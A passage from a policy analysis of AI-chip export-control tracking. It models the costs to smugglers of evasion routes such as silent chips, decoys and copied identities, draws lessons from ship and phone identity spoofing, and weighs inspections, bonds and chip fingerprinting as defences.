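Substitution would become the cheapest route sooner for a company like Company-1 than for the evader in the table. Such a company could recover the $5 million cost of a copied identity within one quarter, at about $800 per chip, while a shell company that buys 100 chips a year could never recover it.

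A large buyer also exhausts the cheaper routes sooner. Someone who wants 6,000 new Blackwells every quarter can't easily assemble the same computing power from 15,000 used H100s, because those belong to many owners, some of whom will refuse to sell. The chips may still exist at stage 4, but this buyer can't get enough of them.

Above all, a repeat buyer could lose its supplier. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed a sales executive at an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, who said his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for GPUs. Access to the next shipment seems to be enough incentive for a company that needs one to adopt tracking, and it gives a dishonest repeat buyer a reason to keep its check-ins looking normal.

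### Changing one input at a time

Decoys are the cheapest route at stage 5. The next table shows how far each input would have to fall from its stage 5 value, with the others unchanged, before another route became cheaper.

| Input | Value at stage 5 | Decoys stop being cheapest below |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly chance of exposure if chips go silent | 50% | 12.5% |
| Cost of exposure (F) | $20 million | $1.25 million |
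| Cost of Chinese chips per H100-equivalent-year | $44,900 | About $22,800 |
| Share of hidden rentals that BIS catches each year | 15% | About 12% |

When exposure costs $20 million, even mediocre follow-up of silent front companies makes a $500 decoy worth buying. When exposure costs only $1 million, the decoy becomes worth buying once the authority exposes 60% of silent front companies each quarter, while false software reports become worthwhile at only 12% to 30%. A hardware key therefore lets an authority investigate silence much more aggressively before cheap front companies turn to substitution.

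Stronger follow-up is worthwhile even if it leads to decoys. At stage 1, the front company in the table has an expected cost of $30 per smuggled chip. At stage 5, its expected cost with decoys is $2,500 per chip, including $2,000 from the remaining risk of exposure.

Hao Global shows how cheap a front company can be. A prosecutor called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Its owner founded it in 2014, left it inactive for ten years and then ran its chip purchases from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He also didn't need much of his own money. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme, according to EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities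 shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

But F includes undelivered stock as well as the company's registration. The company's first sale involved $10.8 million of chips. If agents had seized that whole order, the loss would have been far above the $1.25 million at which a $500 decoy becomes worthwhile. In February 2025 they stopped a shipment, but it contained only 32 chips, worth about $900,000 at the average price of those that reached China. Moving chips in small lots keeps F low even if the total is large. An authority that wants front companies to be costly to lose should therefore consider their undelivered stock as well as how easily someone can register a company.

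Stage 5 makes smuggling more expensive by raising F, but it also creates most of the demand for substitution. A front company that would have abandoned its chips when F was $1 million will pay for decoys when F is $20 million.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman. At that pace it would ship about 1.1 million in the year, fewer than the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's median forecast, though the 950DT, due in the last quarter, could raise the total. The column doesn't break down shipments by model, so its figure is a poor guide to how much computing power Huawei delivered.

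More output moves the crossing point only if it makes the chips cheaper or easier to get. If Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, is twice as fast as the 950DT for the same money, it will cost about $22,400 per H100-equivalent-year. That is slightly less than smuggling with decoys costs at stage 5, so the crossing point would disappear for buyers who could get enough 960DTs. For work limited by memory speed, such as generating text, the 950DT already costs about that much.

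For training, however, if weaker software cut the 960DT's useful time from 75% to 50%, it would cost nearly $34,000, and decoys would remain much cheaper. Decoys would also be cheaper than the 960DT if smuggled chips cost only 1.5 times the lawful price, because smuggling with decoys would then cost about $18,100.

Like NVIDIA and AMD, the column argues that strict controls speed up foreign rivals, and it cites satellites after 1998 as a precedent. Stronger foreign rivals would delay the crossing point or remove it, but an authority can hardly count a stronger Chinese chip industry as a success for tracking.

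The crossing point is very sensitive to how well BIS enforces the rental limit. If BIS caught only 5% of hidden rentals a year, the operator could profitably charge about $19,100 per H100-equivalent-year. Renting would then be cheaper than both legacy H100s and smuggling with decoys, so substitution would not become the cheapest route at any stage.

BIS could also change the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on it and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. To allow a single cluster of 10,000 H100s, BIS would have to raise the threshold from 12 million to about 158 million TPP, the rule's measure of chip speed. If it did, renting lawfully at $16,400 would be cheapest throughout. Halving the threshold would matter less to someone running models at separate sites, who would need 27 data centres instead of 14.

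A court challenge could remove the limit unless Congress authorises the limit first. NVIDIA lobbied against the rule beforehand, according to The Tech Portal, but now says it supports such legislation.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that an evader chooses the cheapest route. A state buyer may choose the most secret one, or use several at once so that losing one doesn't stop its programme. It might also value secrecy at more than $75 million, in which case even keeping a real chip behind would be worth the $30,000 cost. The table of routes therefore can't rule out substitution by such a buyer at any stage, including the present one.

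Corrupt insiders can make decoys either more useful or unnecessary. With a friendly auditor, a smuggler runs less risk in showing a bad replica. In a case related to Hao Global's, prosecutors accuse an executive of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China, Covering Katy News reports. Suppose a front company diverts 4,000 chips a year and can pay $1 million to bribe the person who follows up silent chips. The bribe costs $250 per chip, half the price of the copied identity, and the company no longer needs decoys because nobody acts on the silence. The authority's records would look much the same as if the regime had deterred substitution.

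Rewards can also induce insiders to talk. CNAS recommends a whistleblower reward programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay an informant 10% to 30% of the penalty. The reward on a $200 million penalty would be $20 million to $60 million, which few smugglers could match with a bribe. But the programme would work only if the authority could collect the penalty.

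The formula also treats each front company's risk as separate from the others'. This is a poor assumption for copied identities, because the $500 price depends on spreading the $5 million over 10,000 chips. One front company needs ten quarters to divert that many. Ten companies could do it in one quarter by sharing the same flaw, but then a single discovery might expose all of them. If each has a 10% chance of discovery per quarter, the chance that at least one is discovered is

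1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

In this example, each company would face a 50% risk from letting its chips go silent. Sharing becomes riskier than that at seven companies, where the combined risk reaches 52%. Silent front companies can also expose each other, for instance through a common supplier, which would make sharing look better by comparison.

Governments can deliberately link the risks. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. That threat raises F, and therefore the value of a decoy, for an evader with several front companies in one such country. It also gives the host government a reason to look for decoys.

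Finally, a decoy helps only against checks made where the chip is supposed to be. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell servers in Shanghai, and that their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed they had originally gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. A perfect replica in Malaysia would not have prevented that discovery. The US has also reportedly hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments, according to The Tech Portal. If discoveries like these added a separate 20% risk each quarter, the total quarterly risk would rise from 50% to 60% with silent chips and from 10% to 28% with decoys. The most worth spending on a decoy would then fall from $8,000 to $6,400.

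Electricity records would lower the ceiling further, because they could expose decoys that don't work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If a thousand B200s were missing, a site should use about 2 megawatts less than its declared stock would at full load. If comparing the two figures raised the risk with decoys from 10% to 30%, the ceiling would halve to $4,000. An honest data centre with idle machines would show the same shortfall, so someone would still have to visit.

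## What evaders did when ships and phones were tracked

The cost model predicts that evaders will go silent while it is safe to do so, and switch to false identities once someone starts to punish silence. We can test this against ships and mobile phones, which governments have tracked for years by identity numbers that the holder can often change. The prediction is only moderately accurate. False identities spread after enforcement in some places, but before it among ships supplying North Korea and phones in Pakistan.

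### How a ship reports its identity

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which began as a way to prevent collisions. Since December 2004, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has required AIS on ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail internationally. A broadcast can include both an IMO number, which stays with the hull for life, and an MMSI number, which identifies the ship's radio equipment and can change when the ship changes owners.

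Neither number is firmly tied to the ship. *Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a study for C4ADS, found that seafarers share the passcodes for reprogramming some transponders in online forums, and that evaders can buy extra transponders. Broadcasting a false number is therefore about as easy as making a data centre's software report a false serial number. But a borrowed number can be detected if the size listed for it in the IMO's register doesn't match the ship's, or if it appears in two places at once.

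### From silence to false positions

Windward's *The Dark Side of AIS* describes the sequence the model predicts. Evaders first switched off their transponders. Regulators then clamped down, notably in a 2020 advisory from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and ships that stopped transmitting became obvious suspects. Evaders responded by broadcasting false positions and identities.

Figures from Windward, which sells software that detects these tricks, suggest that going silent remained much more common than faking a position. Windward counted about 588,000 lost AIS signals in the second quarter of 2024 and flagged 0.7% of them, or about 4,100, as a sanctions risk. It had identified just over 2,500 cases of false positions in a little over three years, or about 200 a quarter. That makes suspicious silences about 20 times as common, although a ship can go silent many times and a single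 false track can last for weeks.

The same figures show why it is hard to punish ships for going silent. Over 99% of the lost signals did not look like sanctions evasion, and some crews switch off their transponders to hide from pirates or missiles. An authority that investigated every lost signal would spend nearly all its time on ships that showed no sign of evading sanctions. Chips that stop reporting could cause the same problem.

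### Sanctioned ships with new names

Ships supplying North Korea don't fit the predicted order. Smugglers had long altered their ships' appearance or broadcast false positions, according to MarineLink's *Smugglers Fake Ship Identities to Evade North Korea Sanctions*, and several had taken on whole new identities before the 2020 advisory:

- **December 2017.** The Xin Sheng Hai, which had allegedly exported North Korean coal, began broadcasting as the Talent Ace six hours after it stopped using its own identity. South Korea detained it a month later.
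- **Late 2018.** The Kingsway, under UN sanctions since 2017, took on a new identity. South Korean officials stopped it in May 2021, about 30 months later, according to Global Trade Review's *Vessel identity laundering*.
- **Mid-2019.** The tanker Subblic took over the identity of a clean ship, the Hai Zhou 168.
- **October 2019.** The New Konk stopped using its own numbers. In 2020 it broadcast the MMSI number of another ship, and the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions, identified it from satellite images, as The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* reports.

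The first three were cases of what Boling and colleagues call identity laundering, which they had found on at least 11 ships. The operators trick the IMO into issuing a new number instead of borrowing an existing one. In the direct version, they repaint the sanctioned ship, present it as newly built and register it again. In the indirect version, they get the new registration for a clean ship and use its old identity for the sanctioned one. This costs far more than reprogramming a transponder. In the Subblic's case, a shipyard in Thailand rebuilt the deck and superstructure of a tanker from 1986 so it could pass as new.

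Operators paid for borrowed identities while staying silent still worked. The Subblic hadn't broadcast under its own identity since 2018, yet UN observers knew of at least 17 oil deliveries it made to North Korea in 2019 and 2020. It used its borrowed identity only "occasionally", according to a draft of the UN Panel's report seen by NK News. This evader seems to have kept both silence and substitution available, whereas the model treats them as alternatives.

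The operators probably paid because the ships' true names had become useless. UN sanctions can bar a ship from ports worldwide, and banks and flag registries (the national offices that register ships) turn it away. Going silent at sea doesn't solve these problems. The Xin Sheng Hai obtained registration in Togo as the Talent Ace, and reportedly a safety classification too. The model's formula can explain this only if the cost of silence includes lost services as well as the risk of exposure. The alleged Super Micro scheme was similar, since the buyer needed its replicas in order to keep receiving servers.

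### Identities of scrapped ships

More recently, tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often called the shadow fleet, have used the identities of scrapped ships. A scrapped ship no longer broadcasts its IMO number, so the evader avoids the most obvious contradiction of two ships broadcasting the same number from different places. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) found 46 scrapped tankers' IMO numbers in use, up from 19 a year earlier.

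Lloyd's List attributes the rise to tightening sanctions, which again suggests that blacklisting drove it more than enforcement against ships that stopped transmitting. S&P Global (2025) says that evaders had used the method for several years, but OFAC formally acknowledged it only in April 2025, according to Windward's *The Return of the Dead*. RUSI's *Russian ‘zombie’ tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026) reports that a sanctioned Russian tanker was still using such a number when it sailed through the Channel in January 2026.

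Evaders are also faking the records that could expose a borrowed number. A ship under a false flag claims a registration it doesn't have. The number of these ships doubled between January and October 2025, according to a Windward analyst at a webinar covered by Riviera (2025). Windward's *Sanctioned, Stateless, and Still Sailing* (2025) puts them at 29% of the shadow fleet. Lloyd's List reports that stolen tanker identities increasingly come with fraudulent flags, which makes them harder to check. A chip registry would face a similar problem if the leases and audit reports behind its entries were false.

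### Phones can't stay silent

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI. The first eight digits identify the type of phone, and the next six identify the individual phone. The phone sends its IMEI to the network when it connects, and the network can refuse service if the number is on a blocked list. Unlike a ship or a chip, a phone can't perform its main function without transmitting. The model therefore predicts that people will copy IMEIs as soon as copying is cheaper than registering.

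Turkey is a good example of this, although the evidence is official allegations with no count of copied numbers. Owners must register phones they bring in from abroad. A phone with two SIM slots has two IMEIs, and officials allege that some people registered the second one for use on a different phone. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye moves to shut down unregistered dual IMEI devices* reports that owners of improperly registered phones had until 1 May 2026 to pay 54,258 lira, about $1,212, or lose service. A false number could be worth roughly that fee to an owner, at most. BTK, the Turkish telecoms regulator, now requires anyone adding a second IMEI to prove that both numbers belong to the same phone, according to its notice *e-Devlet IMEI kaydet hizmeti kapsamında yapılan bildirimlere ilişkin bilgilendirme*. It accepts screenshots as proof, so the check is still fairly weak.

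### Pakistan blocked millions of numbers

Pakistan began blocking unregistered phones on 15 January 2019, through a system called DIRBS, but exempted phones already in use. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority says it registered those phones and, if a phone's IMEI didn't meet the industry standard, tied that IMEI to the owner's phone number. These phones resemble legacy chips, except that Pakistan recorded them.

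Many people seem to have switched to legal phones. *Device Homologation Best Practice* (Khalid, 2023), a presentation by an official at the regulator, shows that commercial imports and local production together fell from 21.7 million phones in 2016 to 17.3 million in 2018, then rose to 28 million in 2019 and 37.6 million in 2020. Local production was already growing, so blocking can't explain the whole increase, but the timing suggests that blocking made smuggled phones much less attractive.

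Many false phone identity numbers (IMEIs) were probably in use before Pakistan started tracking phones. ITU's *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), a report by the UN's telecoms agency, says that Pakistan blocked about 53 million IMEIs in 2019, the tracking system's first year, including 15 million false ones. Makers of counterfeit phones use invalid or copied numbers even without tracking, because proper ones would add to their costs.

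Later counts don't show whether cloning increased. Daily Times' *PTA blocks over 175,000 illegal IMEI devices* (2021) reported 880,780 cloned IMEIs in use with 5.28 million phone numbers, about six per IMEI. ProPakistani's *PTA Has Blocked 175,000 Stolen and Millions of Modded Mobiles Using DIRBS* (2023) gave the same figures 15 months later, so both articles seem to report a single count. The News' *PTA blocks nearly 100m mobile devices* (2026) put duplicate and cloned phones at about 27 million for the fiscal year 2024–25, but that figure may be a running total and may use a different definition.

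The detection rules also miss small-scale copying. According to Khalid, mobile operators send their records to DIRBS, which flags an IMEI as a duplicate if it appears with at least eight phone numbers in 30 days and with more than 2.5 on average. Under that rule, seven phones with one SIM each could share an IMEI undetected. In a Q&A published by GSMA (2023), the mobile industry's trade association, Khalid gave a stricter limit of three phone numbers. DIRBS also flags a phone as a clone if it uses a newer network technology than its supposed model supports, but a clone of an equally modern phone would pass this check.

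### Colombia and India

Colombia has the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. A 2011 law made it a crime to reprogram a phone's IMEI and required databases of registered and blocked phones to be working by January 2012, according to the country's telecoms regulator, the Comisión de Regulación de Comunicaciones. In 2016, about 13% of IMEIs appeared with three or more phone numbers within 30 days. ITU says that controls on duplicate IMEIs started in 2017 and that duplicates then fell sharply.

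The comparison is weaker than it looks. ITU's figures for the decline start in September 2017, after controls had begun, and count duplicates rather than give their share. The 13% also includes honest people who change SIM cards. One operator told the Comisión de Regulación de Comunicaciones that duplicates with valid model codes made up under 0.9% of the phones on its network, as did duplicates with invalid codes. Without figures from before 2012, nobody can tell whether blocking stolen phones caused the copying or only revealed it.

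The number of duplicates can fall without a fall in false identities. ITU says a reprogrammed phone is very hard to detect if its new number belongs to the same model and no other phone is using it. Mobile operators resisted wider checks. Tigo-UNE argued that having an outside company compare numbers across networks would cost too much and cause false alarms. Fundación Karisma (2020), a Colombian digital-rights group, says the government never planned to evaluate the registry and that repeated rule changes failed to stop technical evasion.

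The evidence from India is only anecdotal. Police in Meerut claimed in 2020 that about 13,500 phones shared one IMEI, but they opened a fraud case against the manufacturer and its service centre, not the users (Udayavani, *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked*, 2020). India introduced rules against IMEI tampering in 2017, but in December 2025 the Department of Telecommunications (2025) was still warning that one IMEI could be working in several places at once, which makes it hard to act against that number.

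### How far this applies to chips

The false numbers that came first in Pakistan are weak evidence against applying the model to chips, because NVIDIA has no reason to give two chips the same serial number. The North Korean cases are stronger evidence against it, because they suggest that false identities appear when a device's true identity stops its holder from getting something they need, whether or not anyone punishes silence.

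By that test, chips create less demand for false identities than ships or phones do. A sanctioned tanker needs a port and an unregistered phone needs a network, but a smuggled GPU runs in Shenzhen without anyone checking its serial number. Only the front company that ordered the GPU needs a false identity for it, to protect itself and its next order. Region locking would change this by stopping or slowing any chip without a verified location. The chips' new owners would then want false identities immediately, as owners of unregistered phones do, even if nobody investigated chips that stopped reporting.

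Other differences also limit the comparison:

| | Ships | Phones | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 60,000 in world trade | 165 million subscribers in Pakistan alone in 2019 | Around 14 million recent NVIDIA GPUs outside China |
| Typical value of each | Millions of dollars | Tens to hundreds of dollars | About $70,000 for a B200 |
| Who holds it | A crew working for the owner | The user | A data-centre operator |
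| If it stops reporting | Keeps sailing, but may lose services | Loses mobile service | Keeps computing |
| Cryptographic proof of identity | No | Proposed, not in use by 2020 | On Blackwell, but not on Hopper in Fleet Intelligence |

A single ship is valuable enough to justify a shipyard's work on a false identity, while a false identity for a chip has to be cheap or shared among many chips. Ships are also easier to find. A satellite can photograph a tanker that is reporting a false location, but it can't show which GPUs are inside a building.

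Duplicates should be easier to catch among chips than among phones. People change SIM cards, so a phone registry has to allow several phone numbers for each IMEI. A chip registry could investigate the first time a serial number appeared at two sites. A false serial number that appeared at only one site would still get through, as the numbers of scrapped tankers do when other ships use them.

The histories of ship and phone tracking don't show what evaders do when a hardware key protects a device's identity. In 2020, the ITU described a signed check for phones much like the one for chips, but nobody had yet put it into use. A little evidence from Colombia suggests that evaders look for the weakest devices still allowed. Authorities there found that people were duplicating IMEIs through old 2G phones, according to *Acciones interinstitucionales contra el hurto a celulares*, even though thieves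 seldom stole such phones. Among tracked NVIDIA chips, the Hopper generation is the nearest equivalent to those 2G phones.

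## What to harden first, and when

An authority can strengthen most of its defences against chip smuggling within a year, but a chipmaker needs much longer to change the hardware that holds a chip's identity. The authority should therefore spend its next round of funding on investigators and inspections, and press the chipmaker to start work now on stronger identity binding.

### What each investment costs

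| Investment | What it makes riskier or more expensive | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following up silent chips | Letting smuggled chips go silent | $3.4 million a year per million chips, in the example below | Months |
| Random inspections by auditors | Silence and crude decoys | $2.5 million a year per million chips | 2–5 months to set up |
| Buyer screening | Buying through a front company | Unknown | About a year |
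| Bonds | Abandoning a front company | $560 a year per B200, in the example below | Unknown, but needs no new technology |
| Customer checks at data centres | Renting in secret | Unknown; data centres and suppliers pay | Already in force for new tenants |
| Wider coverage | Buying untracked chips | Under $1 million for simple timed check-ins | 180 days to a year after the Chip Security Act passes |
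| Signed identity checks on Hoppers | False software reports | Low per chip | Probably months, plus the time owners take to install them |
| Stronger keys in new chips | Copying an identity | Unknown | Up to three years, then a year or more to spread |

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes that importers should have to hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of discovering the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. If the risk is the same every quarter, the chance per quarter is

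1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%

compared with about 3.5% in past cases.

Each inspection would cost about $3,000. By the earlier count, about 2.8 million recent NVIDIA GPUs are outside the United States and China. Auditing them would take about 2,350 inspections a year, costing about $7 million. BIS would struggle to do this alone, because it makes only about 1,500 checks a year on goods of every kind and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three officials could set up the auditing programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it.

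If importers choose and pay their own auditors, some will look for lenient ones. The alleged Super Micro scheme relied on a friendly auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing which auditor inspects each site.

Following up on chips that stop reporting should cost about as much as inspections. Suppose a registry covers a million chips in 125,000 servers, and 1% of the servers stop reporting each month for any reason, which makes 1,250 cases a month. If each case takes an hour by phone or video call and 95% are explained that way, eight people can handle the calls, and about 62 cases a month would need a site visit. At $150,000 a year per employee and $3,000 per visit, follow-up would cost about $3.4 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar order, with timed check-ins first and inspections when something looks wrong. They warn that video is easier to stage than a visit,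 since an evader could show an AI-generated feed.

Two bills in Congress would also give investigators more leads. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward whistleblowers. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House (New Kerala, 2026).

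A bond is a deposit that the buyer loses if its chips go missing. The authority already holds the money, so it doesn't have to collect fines abroad. A bond of $7,000 on a $70,000 B200 would cost an honest buyer $560 a year in interest at 8%. An evader with a 50% chance of exposure each quarter would expect to lose $3,500 per silent chip in the first quarter. But the same evader would pay up to $2,800 for a decoy that cut the chance to 10%, so bonds should come with an identity check that cheap decoys can't pass.

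Software can help screen buyers by searching company filings for links to blacklisted firms, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. Data centre operators could compare a tenant's stated plans with public records of its business. BIS's November rule already requires checks on tenants, so BIS's next spending on data centres should go towards catching operators who cheat.

Wider coverage may mean more paperwork, since the Chip Security Act might accept audits or company statements instead of electronic checks. A June 2026 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the government assess the options and their costs. In September, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signals from the chips would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

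### When to start

Nobody can build a stronger key into a chip that has already left the factory. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that research on such features can't be purely reactive, because changes take so long to reach commercial production. Under the Senate bill summarized in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would spend up to a year studying stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering, and could then require them within two more years. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the requirements might not take effect until December 2029.

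Hardened chips then have to outnumber the older ones, which would take about a year if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the stronger key.

An authority should therefore start when the crossing point is nearer than the lead time. The latest safe starting date is

start = crossing date − D − G

where D is the time needed to design and ship the hardened chip and G is the time it takes to become common enough to matter.

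Suppose substitution becomes the cheapest route for ordinary evaders in January 2031. If D is three years and G is one, the chipmaker has to start in January 2027, which is next month. If the crossing point is in January 2030, the earliest likely date under the previous estimates, the work should have started in January 2026. If it is in 2033, the chipmaker can wait until 2029.

If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, substitution is already the cheapest way for large repeat buyers to get around chip tracking. Hardened chips can't stop these buyers before about 2030. Inspectors can make decoys harder to use much sooner by picking servers at random and having the chips in them sign a challenge, which Blackwell chips can already do.

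BIS's actions can make substitution the cheapest route sooner. If BIS plans to investigate every chip that fails to report by 2028, evaders will have more reason to copy identities from then on, so BIS should tell chipmakers about the plan now. A chipmaker can start the hardening work by writing a specification and paying specialists to attack a prototype, then stop if the results or the threat don't justify going further.

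### Is it better to wait for an attack?

Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, argue that waiting can be rational when a defender doesn't know which weakness an attacker will use. The main version of their model has 25 possible attacks. The attacker knows the true cost of each, but the defender has only estimates, which start at $15,000 and rise in steps of $1,000. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. Each round, the defender chooses which attacks to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left if it is profitable.

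If the estimates are exact, the defender's best plan is to block the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less. The table shows what happens as the estimates become less accurate.

| Uncertainty | Attacks blocked if the defender has one chance | Rounds with an attack | Attacks blocked at the start if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
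| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can respond later suffers more attacks but spends less on unnecessary defences, and the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. Böhme and Moore compare this with card fraud in Britain. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals used cloned cards at foreign cash machines, and fraud in purchases made without the card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began to introduce PIN readers for online payments.

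This argument works well for inspections and follow-up, where an authority can change its methods in weeks. It works badly for the chips themselves, because the defender in the model can repair a weakness before the next round but a chipmaker can't.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much repair time matters. Suppose stronger keys cost $5 per chip on 10 million new chips a year, or $200 million over four years. Without them, ten front companies might learn to copy identities and start diverting 500 chips each per quarter. Suppose also that preventing the diversion of one chip is worth $70,000, the price of a B200. If the chipmaker could repair the weakness within a quarter, waiting would risk 5,000 chips, or $350 million, so paying for stronger keys in advance would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack were above 57%. If the repair took four years, waiting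 would risk 80,000 chips, or $5.6 billion, and a chance above 3.6% would be enough. Even if the stronger keys had only a 50% chance of working, that threshold would rise only to about 7%.

Böhme and Moore found that large upfront costs make it rational to protect more in advance when uncertainty is moderate. They note that their model includes only the defender's own losses. A chipmaker doesn't bear most of the harm when a smuggled chip reaches a Chinese military laboratory, so it will tend to wait longer to add protections than is good for the public.

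The table also suggests a danger for a chipmaker designing its next generation. A defender with only one chance to act and very little idea which attack is cheapest does best to protect nothing, and the chipmaker is close to that position. Knowing more about the attacks would help. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work done before a product's release. Such work reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. For AI chips, it could mean paying a laboratory to copy keys from current chips and reporting how much that cost.

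### Signs that evaders have shifted

Waiting also works only if the authority notices the attack. Check-ins alone won't reveal a copied key, so the authority has to look for other evidence.

Duplicate identities are the easiest evidence to find. A serial number listed at two sites may be a typing error or the result of a repair. But if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, and a minute later a server in Manila gets a reply made with the same key within 2 milliseconds, no single chip could have sent both. An authority that sees this even once should assume that someone can copy keys, and it should send inspectors to both sites.

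Investigators should also compare the registry with serial numbers found in China, which could come from online listings, repair requests or loan documents like those for the GB300 rack in Shanghai. If a chip found in Shenzhen is still checking in normally from Malaysia, something else is almost certainly responding in its place. If 60 randomly chosen smuggled chips include no such case, the share with false identities is probably under 5%, because a share of 5% would produce at least one case 95% of the time. A real sample would be weaker evidence, since sellers with something to hide may cover the serial numbers.

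A fall in the number of silent chips is good news only if fewer chips are reaching China. Suppose the number of unexplained silent chips drops from 10,000 a year to 4,000, while sellers in China offer as many chips as before at the same prices. Evaders may have started using false identities or switched to untracked chips. The chips on sale can help show which. Evaders have probably switched to untracked chips if most of those on sale are H100s from before tracking, but false identities are more likely if they are new Blackwells that should be checking in.

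### Identifying a chip by its flaws

Measuring a physical trait of each chip might give it a stronger identity without a long wait for new hardware. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a trait that software alone can measure. They were concerned that evaders could extract secret keys, because the NVIDIA security features protecting those keys are not designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

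Their method makes the many processing units inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which unit updates it first, and the program records the order over many rounds. A random number, called a seed, changes the race each time, so an evader can't replay an old answer. Before selling the chip, the chipmaker would record the chip's results for many seeds. A server could later send one of those seeds, compare the new result with the record and time the reply.

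Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different results.

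These are promising results from a very small test. The test tried to identify which of 24 GPUs had produced a result, but a registry has to establish whether the result came from the listed chip or from a substitute. An evader with thousands of GPUs could choose the substitute that matched best. Tee and Happel also haven't tested whether the fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, changes in temperature or years of use. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), an earlier fingerprinting method, distinguished seemingly identical computers and phones by their GPUs under changing conditions. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about data-centre chips that run hot for years.

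Security is the biggest unknown. The method fails if an evader can predict a chip's answers without having the chip, or can run the program slightly faster. Running it 1% faster would bring the reply 29 milliseconds sooner, enough time for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres each way. Ruling out Qingdao from Seoul needs a margin of 6 milliseconds, or 0.2% of the running time. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an evader who had beaten one couldn't be sure of beating the next.

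The cost per chip looks manageable. A new seed every day for four years would need 1,460 seeds, and eight recorded runs for each seed would take about 9.4 hours in total. Renting a B200 for that long at $3.51 an hour would cost $33. Weekly checks would cost about $5.

If larger tests succeed, chipmakers could start recording the fingerprints of chips already in production. Before fingerprinting a chip already abroad, an inspector would have to confirm its identity in some other way. A weaker kind of fingerprint might be useful in the meantime. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one that identifies a GPU's model from small differences in its arithmetic, but can't identify the individual chip. It might detect an old GPU passed off as a Blackwell, but not one Blackwell substituted for another.

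### Identity first, or follow-up first?

Those who want to harden identity now can point to the thousands of decoys that prosecutors have already described, and to the risk that one shared flaw would suddenly make identities cheap to copy. A chip designed in 2027 may ship in 2029 and still be running in 2033, so a weak design will cause problems for years. Every generation that ships without a stronger key adds millions of chips that nobody can upgrade.

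One reason to fix coverage, staffing and follow-up first is that Fleet Intelligence doesn't cover 93% to 99% of the computing power outside the United States and China. A better key wouldn't help track those chips, or any others that can stop reporting without anyone investigating. More secure chips also wouldn't have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case to an auditor who checked only labels or didn't inspect them in person.

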